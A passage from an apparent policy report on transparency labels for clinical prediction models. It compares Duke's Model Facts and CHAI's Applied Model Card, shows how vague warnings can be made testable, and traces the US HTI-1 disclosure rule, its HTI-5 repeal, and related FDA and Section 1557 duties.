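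Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* later announced a second version of the label, with extra fields to satisfy the US disclosure rule. The blank form, Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025), has 51 fields and a grid for test results, so a completed form will be hard to fit on one page. Its warnings now come under six headings, including "Inappropriate decision support" and the most useful one, "Discontinue use if".

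### The Applied Model Card

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published a draft of its own format, the Applied Model Card, in November 2024. In the instructions, CHAI (2024) says the card's main purpose is transparency, including during procurement and for a health system's internal records. Its first readers are therefore the committee and the purchasing staff, whereas Duke wrote for the clinician who sees an alert on the screen. The table compares Duke's second version with CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* (2024).

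| Subject | Model Facts, version 2 | Applied Model Card |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, hospital, version, approval date, developer | Name, version, release stage, countries, regulatory approval, developer |
| Patients | Target population, and again with the use case | Targeted patient population |
| User and role | Intended user; whether the model informs, augments or replaces judgment | The same, under intended users and workflow |
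| Moment | Time of prediction | Only within the description of the workflow |
| Action | Intervention prompted by the output | How to use |
| Inputs | Source, type, sensitive attributes | Source, type |
| Development data | Place, period, entry rules | "Development data characterization" |
| Test results | Prevalence, AUROC, positive predictive value and sensitivity, for up to six groups of patients | Results and their interpretation, for usefulness, fairness and safety |
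| Warnings | Six headings | Out-of-scope uses, risks and limitations, biases, clinical risk level |
| When to stop | "Discontinue use if" | No field |
| Upkeep | Six lines on monitoring and updates | "Ongoing maintenance" |
| Found in one only | Evidence that the prompted treatment works | Security, reimbursement, patient consent, any general-purpose AI model inside the product |

Neither form has a separate line for the alert threshold, the meaning of a low score, or what happens when an input is missing, so a developer could complete every field and still leave out half of what the emergency nurse needs.

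A developer can complete CHAI's two fields on inputs without listing every variable the model uses. For the source, the developer must say where the necessary data come from. For the type, the developer gives the broad kinds of data, such as health records, waveforms or images, and says whether these are real or synthetic. The developer also states whether the model uses race, ethnicity, language, sex, date of birth and several other personal characteristics. The developer of a sepsis model could therefore answer "health record data" and add that the model uses age but not race, without disclosing whether it uses data on antibiotics.

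CHAI's completed example shows how this can go wrong. It describes a product from the company Aidoc that flags suspected bleeding on head CT scans for a radiologist. Under "Input data source", Aidoc mostly describes the hospitals and clinics that supplied its training images, rather than the source of the model's inputs. Under "Known biases or ethical considerations", it enters "None", but the card later reports that the race of the test patients was unavailable, so nobody could have checked for differences by race. An accurate entry would have been "Not tested by race". CHAI notes that the example is illustrative and still under review.

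CHAI's *Applied Model Card* is still listed as a "current draft release" on the registry's page, which now also offers the template in a machine-readable form. When CHAI announced the public registry in February 2025, 36 organizations backed it, including Kaiser Permanente, Stanford Medicine and Duke Health, though these supporters may never have published a card. Developers can post cards for free without joining CHAI, according to Healthcare Dive.

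CHAI's own *Case Study* (2026) reports on 15 health systems that described how they buy AI products. They spent two weeks to two months evaluating each product, much of it chasing missing documents. Nabla, a company that has published a card in the registry, found that most of the information already existed but "just wasn't formal". The health systems found the card a useful starting point but also needed information about continuous monitoring and incident response. This evidence all concerns the work of committees and gives no indication that a doctor or nurse has used the card with a patient.

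### Rewriting three vague warnings

A warning is testable if two people looking at the same patient and the same screen would agree on whether it applies. Many published warnings do not meet this standard.

The Sepsis Watch label advises against use in intensive care "without further evaluation". Everyone can agree on whether a patient is in intensive care, but not on how much evaluation is enough. A hospital could write instead:

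> Clinicians should not use this score once the patient is in intensive care, because the model was not trained for patients there. The unit may start using it after a test on its own patients shows that at least 1 in 5 alerts is correct.

The figure of 1 in 5 is only an example, and the unit's doctors should choose their own. The last sentence could go on the committee's copy, since a nurse needs only the first.

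Aidoc's entry for out-of-scope uses restricts the product to triage by "appropriately trained medical specialists". It does not define the training, and every radiologist will assume that they have it. The rest of the card contains what a better warning needs. The product is for adults and for scans without contrast dye, and its preview images are not for diagnosis. On 220 test scans, its sensitivity of 96.15% and specificity of 94.83% correspond to 4 missed bleeds out of 104 and 6 false alarms among 116 scans without a bleed. The warning could read:

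> This software is only for head CT scans without contrast in patients aged 18 or over. Clinicians should not diagnose from the preview image. In testing, the software missed 4 of 104 bleeds, so an unflagged scan may still show a bleed and should be read within the usual time limit.

A third example comes from a different kind of tool. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Solution Facts* (2024) adapts the Model Facts label to Duke Health Policy Chat, which uses a language model to answer staff questions about hospital policies. Staff should stop using it, according to the label, if "clinical staff raise concerns" that changes in policy have made it less accurate. This doesn't settle how many concerns are enough, or who decides. Since the tool reloads its policy documents every week, a testable version is easy to write (the numbers for the monthly check are invented):

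> Use of Policy Chat should stop if its documents are more than 7 days old, or if the monthly check of 50 questions finds more than 2 answers that the cited policy does not support.

Precise warnings take more work, because someone has to run the monthly check and replace figures such as "4 in 104" when the developer releases a new version. A sharp limit can also be too strict for a particular patient. One of the Dutch clinicians made this objection about age. The card can allow for this by marking some limits as absolute and others as reasons for caution.

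### Language models

Conditions of use are harder to write for a language model, because it often has no score or threshold, and the same model can summarize a chart, suggest a billing code or answer a question about a drug. CHAI avoids part of the problem by limiting its card to products with a defined health use, which excludes general-purpose models on their own.

The card proposed in *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* handles it through its "clinical boundary" section, which ties the model to one user and one task, such as help with documentation or a suggestion for triage. For a tool that drafts discharge summaries, the section might read:

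> This model is for the doctor who treated the patient. It produces only a draft, and the doctor should check every drug and dose against the medication list before signing. No one should ever send a summary that no doctor has signed.

Sensitivity and specificity don't describe errors in a summary well, so for models that generate text, the card should include an audit of errors, covering invented statements, omissions and clinically unsafe summaries. If omissions are the most common error, a doctor will catch more mistakes by comparing the summary with the chart than by rereading the summary.

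The proposal does not demonstrate this part of the card. Its worked example uses 498,000 artificial notes and a model that removes identifying details and assigns diagnosis codes. The model does not write summaries, and the performance figures are placeholders.

Duke's label for Policy Chat adapts an older format to a language-model tool. The label tells staff to ask focused questions, such as where to place an electrode pad on the patient, and gives examples of questions the tool should not answer, including "Should I replace this policy?" Sample questions may well teach users the limits faster than a definition would. But the label also tells hospitals to test the tool on a "diagnostic cohort", which makes no sense for a tool that answers questions about policies and does not assess patients. The label also provides little evidence that the tool works. The tool searches 3,719 documents,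 and Duke used nine questions to test whether it found the right ones. In a second test, of whether the answers matched the documents, it scored 21 points out of 24. Seven answers got full marks, and the other three points were for an answer whose accuracy the testers could not determine.

### Mental-health tools

In the examples so far, a clinician uses the model to help care for a patient, but someone using a mental-health chatbot may be alone with it. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology*, wrote a label for such products through a committee of the American Psychiatric Association. They consider the Duke and CHAI formats too full of complex metrics and jargon for typical clinicians and patients.

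Their label has eight sections: identifying information, intended use, warnings, risks and limitations, model information, clinical evidence, accessibility, and privacy. The main text is for both patients and clinicians and is meant to be readable by a sixth-grader (about age 11 or 12). A separate layer for clinicians contains more technical details, including the model's inputs.

The conditions of use differ most from those for a sepsis model. The developer must say whether the product suits children and people with a serious mental illness, and whether a health professional should supervise its use. The warnings section covers whether the product is appropriate in a crisis, whether its responses could put the user in danger, and where the user should turn if a crisis goes beyond what it can handle. The last item has no counterpart in the Duke or CHAI forms. A person in crisis who reads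 "not for use in emergencies" needs a phone number, whereas a hospital nurse who distrusts a score can examine the patient.

Another section of the label covers evidence that this type of product has caused harm, including neglect of human support, psychosis or death. Developers have little commercial reason to report such evidence candidly, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not want to disclose unfavorable information. They filled in the label for an imaginary app for people with schizophrenia, but have not yet tested whether the label improves anyone's understanding or decisions. They say they still have to consult several groups, including patients and developers.

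### Whether warnings mainly protect the developer

A skeptical clinician could say that warnings exist to shift blame. A developer loses nothing by adding a broad exclusion, and after an accident it can point out that the user ignored it. Parts of the Aidoc example support this suspicion. The card states three times that users should combine the results with other information and their professional judgment. Its risk section describes the consequence of a missed bleed as extra time and lower efficiency for the radiologist, but does not mention that the patient might wait longer for treatment.

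One reply is that saying nothing protects the developer even better. When Sendak and colleagues proposed their label, they observed that nobody expected model developers and promoters to provide instructions for use or to answer for the consequences of misuse. A specific warning also gives hospitals something to test. A hospital can check "Missed 4 bleeds in 104" against its own scans, and if the product misses 15 in 100 there, the developer will have to explain the difference. No result could contradict "use professional judgment". The objection is therefore strong against vague warnings but much weaker against testable ones.

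It also applies to documentation as a whole. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* calls the problem "transparency theater", meaning extensive documents that nobody verifies or updates. Its answer is to link each statement to a logged event, such as a training run, and to measure completeness:

> completeness = mandatory fields filled in / all mandatory fields

Checking the log can reveal a false statement about the training data. A high completeness score is easier to get, since "Known biases: None" counts as a filled field.

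Hospitals can write their own warnings rather than leave them to the vendor. Duke's idea of a new label for each hospital would allow the clinical lead, who has to work with the consequences, to write the local version. Some warnings can also be built into the tool so that they don't depend on anyone reading them. For example, software can hide a sepsis score when the patient enters intensive care. Duke did something similar with its warning against automatic treatment. A patient went onto the Sepsis Watch treatment list only after the attending physician had reviewed the case and confirmed it.

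## The US disclosure rule for health record software and its repeal

A hospital can test a model on its own patients and write its own warnings, but only the developer can say whose records were used to build it. From January 2025, a rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), required some developers to disclose this and much else. Less than a year later, under a new administration, ONC proposed repealing the requirements, and it finalized the repeal in October 2026.

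### How a voluntary program came to bind vendors

ONC certifies health record software, and developers apply for certification by choice. ONC can't order a hospital to use a particular product, but Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, pays hospitals less if they don't show that they use certified software in certain ways. As a result, few vendors can sell to hospitals without certification. According to National Law Review, over 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians have certified software.

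Medicare's requirements build on a list of minimum functions that ONC calls the "Base EHR". ONC can change the software in nearly every US hospital by changing that list. The Federal Register (2024) published such a change on January 9, 2024, in a rule called HTI-1. According to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023), a new criterion for "decision support interventions", a term that covers alerts, scores and recommendations, joined the list on January 1, 2025. A vendor that refused to meet the criterion would have put its customers' Medicare payments at risk.

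HTI-1 distinguished two kinds of decision support. An "evidence-based" intervention follows a rule that people wrote, such as a reminder that a patient is due for a vaccine. A "predictive" intervention, such as a sepsis score, uses a model that learned relationships from training data. Older certification rules already required disclosure of a few facts about evidence-based interventions, such as the guideline behind a reminder and who funded the work. HTI-1 lengthened that list to 13 items and created a list of 31 for predictive interventions.

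### The 31 source attributes

The regulation calls each item a "source attribute". ONC's guide to the criterion, *Decision support interventions* (2025), lists the 31 source attributes for predictive tools in nine groups.

| Group | Number | What the developer had to describe | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer and contact; funder; the value the tool produces; whether it is a prediction, a recommendation or something else | Use |
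| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users; whether the tool informs, augments or replaces a clinician's decision | Use and populations |
| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Tasks, situations and patients to avoid; known risks and limitations | Use |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Entry rules for the training data; use of nine kinds of personal data; how well the training data represent different groups; how relevant the data are to the intended setting | Inputs and populations |
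| Fairness | 2 | Efforts to make the output fair; efforts to reduce bias | Populations |
| External validation | 4 | Where the test took place; who ran it; which groups it included; how it worked | Populations |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on data from the original source; the same on outside data; studies of the effect on patients | Populations and use |
| Monitoring | 4 | How the developer checks validity and fairness over time; results for both on local data | Use |
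| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool, and how often it corrects poor performance | Use |

The list covers patients and conditions of use well, and it includes several facts that were later reused in the Duke and CHAI forms. But it covers little about inputs. Its only item on them is whether the tool uses race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances such as housing, or formal assessments of a patient's health status.

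A developer could therefore meet the regulation's minimum without listing the input variables, as it could with CHAI's form, though it was free to list more. Antibiotic orders fall outside all nine kinds of data, so a hospital that received all 31 attributes for version 1 of Epic's sepsis model might not have learned that the model used these orders as an input, which was its main weakness.

The performance items also require "validity" without naming a measure, so a developer could give an AUROC and leave out the sensitivity, the positive predictive value and the alert threshold. For 11 of the 31 attributes, the software could show only that the information was not available. These include everything about external validation and the results on local data, which a buyer needs most.

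### Who could open and edit them

The software had to show the attributes in plain language to "a limited set of identified users", and each hospital decided who those users were. A hospital could include every doctor on the wards or only the few people who configure alerts, so it could comply even if most of its clinicians could not access the information.

The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, an association for people who work in health information technology, explains that the same kind of limited group could write and revise attributes. This was potentially the most useful part of the rule. Under "validity on local data", a hospital could replace "not available" with its own finding, such as "1 in 7 flagged patients had sepsis, March to August". It could also add its own fields, including the full list of inputs if the vendor supplied one.

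Certified software also had to export users' feedback on decision support. According to HIMSS, each record contains the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and any comments. These records show what a doctor did about an alert, but not whether the doctor had opened the attributes. That gap became important when ONC asked whether anyone was reading the attributes.

Developers also had to analyze each predictive tool they supplied for risks to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, and act to reduce those risks. They had to set rules for how they obtained and managed data, and publish a summary of these practices. From January 2025, they had to keep both the attributes and the risk practices up to date.

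### Tools that escaped the rule

The full duties applied only to tools that a certified developer supplied as part of its own product. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, ONC first proposed a wider rule and narrowed it after receiving comments. The change is understandable, since a record vendor would struggle to vouch for a model that another company trained.

| Tool | Who had to supply the attributes |
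|---|---|
| A record vendor's own sepsis model, sold with its software | The vendor |
| Another company's model that the vendor includes in its product | The vendor |
| Another company's model that the hospital buys separately | No one |
| A model the hospital built for itself, such as Duke's Sepsis Watch | No one |

The third row still applies even if the separate model takes its data from the certified record and sends its score back to the clinician's usual screen, according to *Taking a closer look at ONC's AI transparency regulations* (2024). The record software had to provide fields for the hospital to enter that model's attributes, but nobody had to fill them in. ONC also dropped a proposal that the software should indicate when this information was missing, as Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* notes. A nurse could therefore see two scores side by side, one from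 a model with 31 attributes listed and the other from a model with none, without any sign of the difference.

HTI-1 did not require hospitals to produce the 31 attributes for models they build themselves, but some hospitals may have thought it did. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an online handbook, says they must.

### The forecast of $3 billion

ONC had to estimate what disclosure would achieve before it adopted HTI-1. As examples, it calculated figures for sepsis and for hospital stays that good outpatient care could have prevented. For sepsis, it forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years.

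The forecast assumed that a hospital would compare sepsis models by their attributes and choose a more sensitive one, which would catch more cases. Clinicians would then treat those patients sooner, and the patients would need less care. Whoever chooses the model would have to read the attributes for this to work, but bedside staff would not.

Each step is open to doubt. Many hospitals use the sepsis model that comes with their record software, and replacing it with a competitor's takes money and staff. Michigan kept version 1 of Epic's model for more than three years after its own researchers had criticized it. A hospital can also raise sensitivity by lowering the alert threshold, but this causes more false alarms. Detecting sepsis saves money only if the alert reaches someone who would otherwise have acted later. "Up to $3 billion" was the upper limit of an optimistic scenario, so the absence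 of such savings in the first year is only weak evidence against the rule having had a smaller effect.

### The case for repeal in December 2025

On December 29, 2025, the office, then named ASTP/ONC, proposed a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), would have removed all the source attributes, including those for written rules, and the duty to manage risks.

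One reason was that, according to developers, most clinical users lacked the time or the technical background to engage with the attributes during care. This claim came from a letter by the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to comply. Those companies had an interest in making the claim, but the part about time is consistent with evidence from Duke, where clinicians closed most pop-ups within three seconds, too quickly to read 31 items.

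ASTP/ONC also said it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute, or that the rule had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It knew of no published research showing that hospitals now evaluated AI better. It concluded that its earlier belief in the value of the information "was incorrect" and that the benefits it had forecast were not appearing.

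The EHR Association also complained about the **uneven burden**. Certified vendors had to document their models while technology companies selling similar tools did not, which the association called "simply unacceptable". ASTP/ONC agreed that the treatment was inconsistent and said it lacked the legal authority to apply one policy to everyone. The complaint has merit, as the table of exempt tools shows, but extending the duty to the other companies could also have made the treatment equal. ONC could not do that alone, so it could treat everyone equally only by repealing the requirement.

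The last group of reasons concerned policy. HTI-1 had cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and one on safe AI. President Trump revoked both in January 2025, and three days later ordered agencies to review what they had done under the AI order and to remove obstacles to American leadership in AI. ASTP/ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the attributes more than six months before Biden's AI order, but judged that they shared the order's aims and that removing them would comply with the new policy. It also said that developers found the requirements harmful to innovation. Evidence about readers could not rebut this policy reason, because a government may choose to have fewer rules.

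HTI-5 contained a smaller change that is easier to defend. HTI-1 had required certified software to support predictive tools that use any item in a national list of standard health data. That list includes a patient's phone number and the type of phone, which few clinical models will need. The proposal limited the requirement mainly to clinical data such as diagnoses, medications, laboratory results and notes.

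### What the missing evidence can prove

A lack of evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that evidence would have turned up if the claim were true. The relationship is simple to write down:

> probability of use, given no public trace = *p* × (1 − *d*) / (*p* × (1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability someone gave to use before looking for a trace, and *d* is the chance that real use would have left one. Suppose a reader thought it as likely as not that hospitals were using the attributes. If use had a 90% chance of leaving a public trace, finding none would cut the probability from 50% to 9%. If the chance was only 5%, the probability would fall to 49%, which is hardly a change. (Both values of *d* are invented.)

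Any use of the attributes in 2025 seems unlikely to have left a trace, because apparently nobody was counting. ASTP/ONC's proposal gives no usage figures for them, though it does for another function, which merges medication lists from different sources. ASTP/ONC argued that doctors widely used that function, citing developers' reports that Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications and that clinicians using Oracle's software had rejected 2.69 million outside medications a month. Those reports covered 2024, the year before the attributes came into force.

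HTI-1 had separately required developers to report usage statistics, but they were not due to begin collecting the first data until 2026 or to submit them until July 2027. None of the planned measures concerned source attributes.

ONC could have asked a few large vendors how many people opened an attribute page in a month. Record software logs what users open, and researchers had already used such logs to study how primary care doctors handled alerts.

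Research on the effects takes even longer. The Michigan test of Epic's first sepsis model was published three years after the model's release, and the comparison at four health systems came four years after the release of version 2. A study of how hospitals chose models in 2025 would have had to be unusually quick to be published in a journal before the end of that year.

Even an accurate count of how often users open the attributes could be misread. In the Boston-area test, the sepsis model flagged about 4,480 hospitalizations. If ten members of a hospital committee each opened the attributes once before approving the model, the log would show one opening for every 448 flagged hospitalizations. A regulator could easily call that negligible, although those ten people decided whether there would be any alerts. Some committees will also have read the same facts in a vendor document, which the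 record software would not log.

None of this shows that the attributes were useful. ASTP/ONC's more modest statement, that nobody had demonstrated a benefit, was correct, and a government may reasonably expect evidence for a rule that costs companies money. The rule may also have added little for customers of Epic, the biggest vendor, because Epic already gave them access to its documentation. There is reasonably good evidence that few clinicians read the attributes at the bedside, but it does not show that the attributes had no value, especially for committees.

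### Objections to the proposal

In a letter dated February 27, 2026, the day the comment period closed, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) opposed removing what it called the model card requirement and compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Most shoppers ignore nutrition labels, but a manufacturer that has to print the salt content may use less salt, and a hospital kitchen may use the figures to choose what to buy. Similarly, a developer that has to write "external validation: not available" might commission a test. It is not known whether any developer did so because of HTI-1.

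A large majority of the comments on this part of the proposal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule. Some argued that the real readers of the attributes are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. The post acknowledges that few clinicians read them at the bedside, but says a committee could ask for them before a tool went live and later compare the vendor's promises with the results.

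Documents from before the dispute support this account of the intended readers. *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, from AHIMA, an association of health information managers, describes the attributes as helping organizations judge whether a predictive tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. ONC's forecast for sepsis also depended on these readers.

There is little evidence that committees used the attributes. Several major academic centers adopted the model card format because of HTI-1, according to the online handbook that was wrong about the rule's reach. The handbook's checklist for new AI tools also includes requesting the attributes from vendors. Duke rewrote its Model Facts label to fit the rule. These examples suggest that some institutions organized their paperwork around the rule, but they don't show whether any of them rejected or changed a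 model as a result.

Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reported in June that hospitals and companies wanted more help from HHS with governance and with evaluating AI tools. The mandatory list of facts was a crude form of such help, but HHS withdrew it four months later without issuing another list.

### The final rule of October 2026

HHS released the final version of HTI-5 on October 26, and it was much milder overall than the proposal. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reported that ONC removed 14 of the program's 60 criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, and revised seven as planned. The final rule kept the decision-support criterion but removed its disclosure requirements. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, it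 removed the attributes themselves, the functions for opening and editing them, the duty to manage risks, and the duty to keep all of this up to date.

Trade and other secondary reports describe ONC's answer to the objections. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter that favors the repeal, reports that ONC had not seen benefits that justified the cost and that the requirements affected a relatively limited group of developers. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but believed that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and for federal nondiscrimination rules.

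"Rarely opened" is a stronger claim than the proposal's "no publicly available evidence", because it describes what clinicians did rather than what the office had found. Nonalgorithmic's account includes no count to support it. More importantly, the claim concerns only clinicians, so it doesn't address the commenters' argument that clinicians were never the main readers.

The point about a limited group of developers is also weaker than it sounds. According to ASTP/ONC's own proposal, Epic, Oracle and MEDITECH together supply most of the record systems in the United States. A rule that binds these three companies reaches most hospitals, even if it exempts hundreds of smaller AI companies.

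#### Why ONC kept the security criteria

The proposal would also have removed all 13 privacy and security criteria, but ONC dropped that part after most commenters opposed it. According to Gayed, they were mainly concerned that without certification, each hospital would have to verify the security functions itself, and that small and rural hospitals have the least bargaining power to get them written into a contract.

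The same reasoning applies to model cards. A rural hospital with one informatics nurse is in no better position to demand training-data details from Epic than to demand an audit log. Gayed defends the different outcomes by arguing that buyers can't easily verify security, while design choices about how a vendor explains its AI can be left to the market. But buyers can't easily verify who was in the development population or what the vendor found in its own tests either. A better defense would be that security functions protect patients whether or not anyone reads about them, whereas a disclosure helps only if someone reads it. That difference is real, so the dispute again depends on whether committees were reading the model cards.

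#### The savings

HHS estimates the savings from HTI-5 at $108.1 million a year from 2027 on, with a present value of $1.55 billion. The present value assumes the savings are permanent and discounts future years at 7%, so it is roughly $108.1 million divided by 0.07. Repealing the model card requirement accounts for only part of these savings, because the estimate covers every change in the rule.

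They still allow a rough comparison with the old forecast. Savings of $3 billion over ten years would average $300 million a year. If HTI-1 had achieved 36% of the forecast's upper limit in sepsis care alone, its benefits would have exceeded the total savings HHS expects from HTI-5. If it had achieved nothing, even a small compliance cost would have been wasted. ONC had no measurements to distinguish these cases when it proposed the repeal.

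The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, though its short statement doesn't mention model cards. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), predicts in its opening pages that lower barriers to certification will bring more competition and give health care providers more choice. More products would be welcome, but a hospital choosing among five sepsis models needs comparable facts about each, and the repeal removes the only federal format that certified vendors shared.

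### What changes on December 28, 2026

GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms that the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for a few amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027. The proposal tied the removal of the attributes to the general effective date, and Nonalgorithmic also gives December 28 as the removal date. The disclosure duties therefore remain in the regulations until then.

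The repeal doesn't forbid disclosure. A vendor can leave its attribute pages in place, and a hospital can ask for the same 31 items, or a better list, in its purchase contract. Laws on medical devices and discrimination still apply to some tools. But certification will no longer require anyone to correct an attribute page when the model changes. A page from 2025 could stay in the software after the vendor retrains the model or replaces its inputs, and hospital staff would see the old figures beside the new score. Hospitals that rely on these pages should check the date and model version on each page, and remove any that the vendor won't commit to updating.

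## Disclosure duties for medical devices and under discrimination and EU law

ONC reportedly defended its repeal by saying that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and federal nondiscrimination rules already cover the safety of algorithms. Both apply to many clinical prediction models and address input variables, but neither directly requires developers to provide a model card. FDA treats disclosure mainly as a condition for staying outside device regulation. The nondiscrimination rule makes hospitals responsible, though they may not know what a vendor's model contains. The European Union has adopted a direct disclosure requirement for developers, but it doesn't yet apply to makers of medical devices.

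### When FDA counts decision support as a device

In December 2016 Congress removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on where the line falls. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, go through the four criteria. Decision support escapes the definition only if it meets all of them:

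1. It does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them.

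Under the first two criteria, a product's legal status depends on its inputs. Vital signs from separate clinic visits generally don't form a "pattern", but FDA gives hourly heart rate and oxygen readings from a patient's health record as an example of a pattern. Adding a stream of readings to a model that used only diagnoses may therefore turn the model into a device.

FDA also lists software as a device if it analyzes a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. Epic's sepsis alert appears to fit that description. Such software fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnosis rather than options to consider, and the fourth because the clinician has to act quickly.

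### What a clinician needs for an independent review

Only the fourth criterion resembles a model card. FDA recommends that a developer provide four kinds of information, and a card can include three of them.

| FDA's recommendation | Where a clinician could find it |
|---|---|
| The product's purpose and intended user | Model card |
| The medical information the software requires as input | Model card |
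| A plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation | Model card |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including what is known and unknown | Only on the screen, with the output |

A warning that a patient's blood count is not yet available belongs in the last row, so a developer who provides only a model card will not meet FDA's recommendations.

The recommendation on inputs goes further than HTI-1, which covered only nine kinds of personal data. But it does not specify how detailed the list must be, so a developer could write "medications" without naming antibiotic orders. The more specific entry would better serve the criterion's purpose.

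Developers have long objected that such disclosure gives away trade secrets. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 version of the guidance seemed to require disclosures that were "virtually impossible" to make, and left unclear how a company could protect proprietary information. FDA's position in 2026 is that software needs adequate background in plain language, even if it is complex or proprietary. The agency asks for a summary of the general approach rather than the formula. It also wants developers to put the facts most relevant to the decision first and keep further detail available, so that they don't overload the reader. A short notice, with a more detailed model card available, would fit that advice well.

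A model card cannot make an urgent alert meet the fourth criterion, though. FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, and expects it to increase when a clinician has no time to weigh other information. Faruq and Deoras illustrate this with a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA does not intend to regulate this tool, but if the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it fails the fourth criterion. This reasoning is consistent with the timing of pop-ups at Duke.

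As with the source attributes, a developer can satisfy the criterion with a page that no clinician opens, because the criterion depends on what the software is *intended* to enable.

### What the January 2026 guidance changed

FDA published the current guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29. It replaced the 2022 version. Critics of that version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

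The largest change concerns software that gives a single answer. The law firm Frier Levitt explains that under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer the clinician several options. FDA still considers that a single specific output fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends not to enforce device requirements, a policy it calls enforcement discretion.

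This matters for risk scores, which are usually a single number. FDA's examples include a tool that estimates a patient's risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The tool supports planning before the operation, and FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. A tool that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during surgery or the hospital stay, so that clinicians can escalate care immediately, remains under FDA's oversight.

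FDA also moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. This probably changes little in practice, because an urgent alert still fails one of them. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates "incremental", which seems right for sepsis alerts but understates the change for slower risk scores.

A product under enforcement discretion is still legally a device, and FDA could change its policy. For now, the developer can sell it without submitting anything for FDA review. More products now depend on the developer's own judgment that it has disclosed enough, and a hospital cannot assume that anyone at FDA has read the model card.

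### The model card in FDA's draft guidance

FDA has drafted its own model card for software that it reviews as a device. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) contains an example card in one appendix and, in another, an example "510(k) summary" that includes a card. A 510(k) is the application in which a company argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA publishes the summary after it clears the device, so hospitals comparing products and researchers who are not customers could read a card placed there.

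The document recommends that labeling cover the model's inputs and outputs, the data behind it, its performance and its known limits. A manufacturer may organize those facts in a card or in another way.

The draft has little legal weight. It is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation" and "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations". A final version would state FDA's current thinking but still not oblige manufacturers to use the card. A hospital can reasonably ask a device vendor for a card in this format, but it should not tell the vendor that FDA requires one.

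### The hospital's duty under Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied it to decision support in a regulation, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024). Section 92.210 has three parts:

- When covered providers use decision-support tools, they must not treat patients unfairly because of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
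- They have an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify uses of tools whose input variables or factors measure any of those characteristics.
- For each such tool, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The prohibition took effect on July 5, 2024, and the other two duties on May 1, 2025. "Covered entity" includes anyone who receives federal financial assistance from HHS, which means nearly every US hospital is covered. The rule applies to any automated or non-automated tool that supports clinical decisions, including paper flowcharts. It therefore includes the models that HTI-1 left out, such as those a hospital builds itself or buys separately from its record software.

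Many tools will trigger the duty to identify because age is an input to most clinical models, including version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. Diagnoses can also trigger the duty, since the regulation defines disability as an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, and a recorded diagnosis of paralysis or dementia comes close to measuring such an impairment.

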